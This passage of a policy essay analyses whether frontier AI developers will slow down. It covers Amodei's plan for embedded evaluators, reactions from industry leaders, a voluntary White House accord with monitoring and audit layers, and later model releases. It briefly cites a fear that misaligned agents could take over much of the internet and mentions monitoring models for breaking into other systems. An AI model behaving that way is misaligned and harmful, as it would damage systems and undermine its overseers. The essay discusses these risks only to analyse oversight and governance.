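Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed a few days later. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second,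 developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, the democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone, which is to accept evaluators. That step requires a developer to give up some secrecy and convenience but little speed, while the limits on speed have to wait for other companies. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he thinks slowing down alone would sacrifice it. He expects such damage within a year and still waits for his rivals, so he probably believes that a company that slowed down seriously on its own would lose more than it gained.

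This doesn't show that he sees a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, a sensible player also begins by showing its rivals what it is doing, and slows down only when they seem likely to do the same. Embedded evaluators could give rivals the information they would need about unreleased models. But a developer that intended to keep racing could make the same offer if it expected the evaluators to have no power over its speed.

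Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but that its details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had now all spoken in favour of a slower pace. Trump, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected the idea, as Expansión reports.

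Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so Huang clearly benefits if it continues. The other positions are harder to explain by self-interest. Meta and xAI were about equally far behind in July, but Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown and Musk supported one. Musk risked very little by supporting one, because a company that is behind benefits if the leaders slow down, and his three-word message didn't commit xAI to anything.

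Critics quoted by TheWrap suspect Amodei's motives, arguing that the rules he wants would secure Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller competitors. This could happen if the rules had a large fixed cost. If evaluators and audits cost every developer $100 million a year, Anthropic, whose sales are running at roughly $65 billion a year, would spend less than 0.2% of its sales on them, while a startup with sales of $200 million would spend half. Costs that grow with a company's size, such as OpenAI's extra 20% for monitoring, do much less to protect incumbents.

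Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* calls the timing of Pachocki's essay "a little suspect", because cheaper models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and others were pressuring OpenAI's prices. A warning that a company's technology is almost too powerful to handle is also good advertising.

These suspicions are reasonable, but they conflict with the claim that no developer can gain from slowing down. If a slowdown would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from newcomers, they have a selfish reason to want one, at least as long as the same rules bind everyone. The public should worry about how such a deal would affect prices, but the danger from AI might still be real. The critics' theory also poorly explains OpenAI's pause in August, since a company that stops its own training run does nothing to hold back a smaller rival.

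### The White House accord and what came after

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control for developers. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. A board committee should oversee all of this.

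Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and imposes no new regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the industry would police itself. When asked why the rules weren't tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which might one day become law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign.

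Nothing in the accord limits how fast anyone develops AI, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that it won't slow the race. Amodei had just called for a slower pace and Zuckerberg and Huang had just rejected one, yet all three signed, so the accord probably contains little that would slow a developer down. Rivals also learn almost nothing from it about who would hold back if others did.

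The accord could still be useful. Companies that meet regularly could agree on what a dangerous capability is and how to test for it, which they would need to do before agreeing on a speed. An outside auditor who already knows a company's systems could later check how fast it is going. But the accord doesn't require auditors to tell a company's rivals what they find, and in a trust game the rivals need that information.

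Anthropic released a stronger model on 9 November, and OpenAI followed on the 17th. METR reported faster progress at Anthropic that same month. Two months after the calls for restraint, there was no public sign that frontier development had slowed.

The November models do not prove that the September statements were only talk, though people who think racing always pays can read them that way. Amodei had said that pacing would not mean an end to training or technical progress, and developers probably began work on the models before anyone called for a slowdown. Developers had no agreement on speed to break, and one with trust-game payoffs would also have kept going while it waited for an agreement.

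When a company releases a model in November, outsiders can't tell whether it could have done so in October. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in evaluators, who might be able to tell once the companies give them full access.
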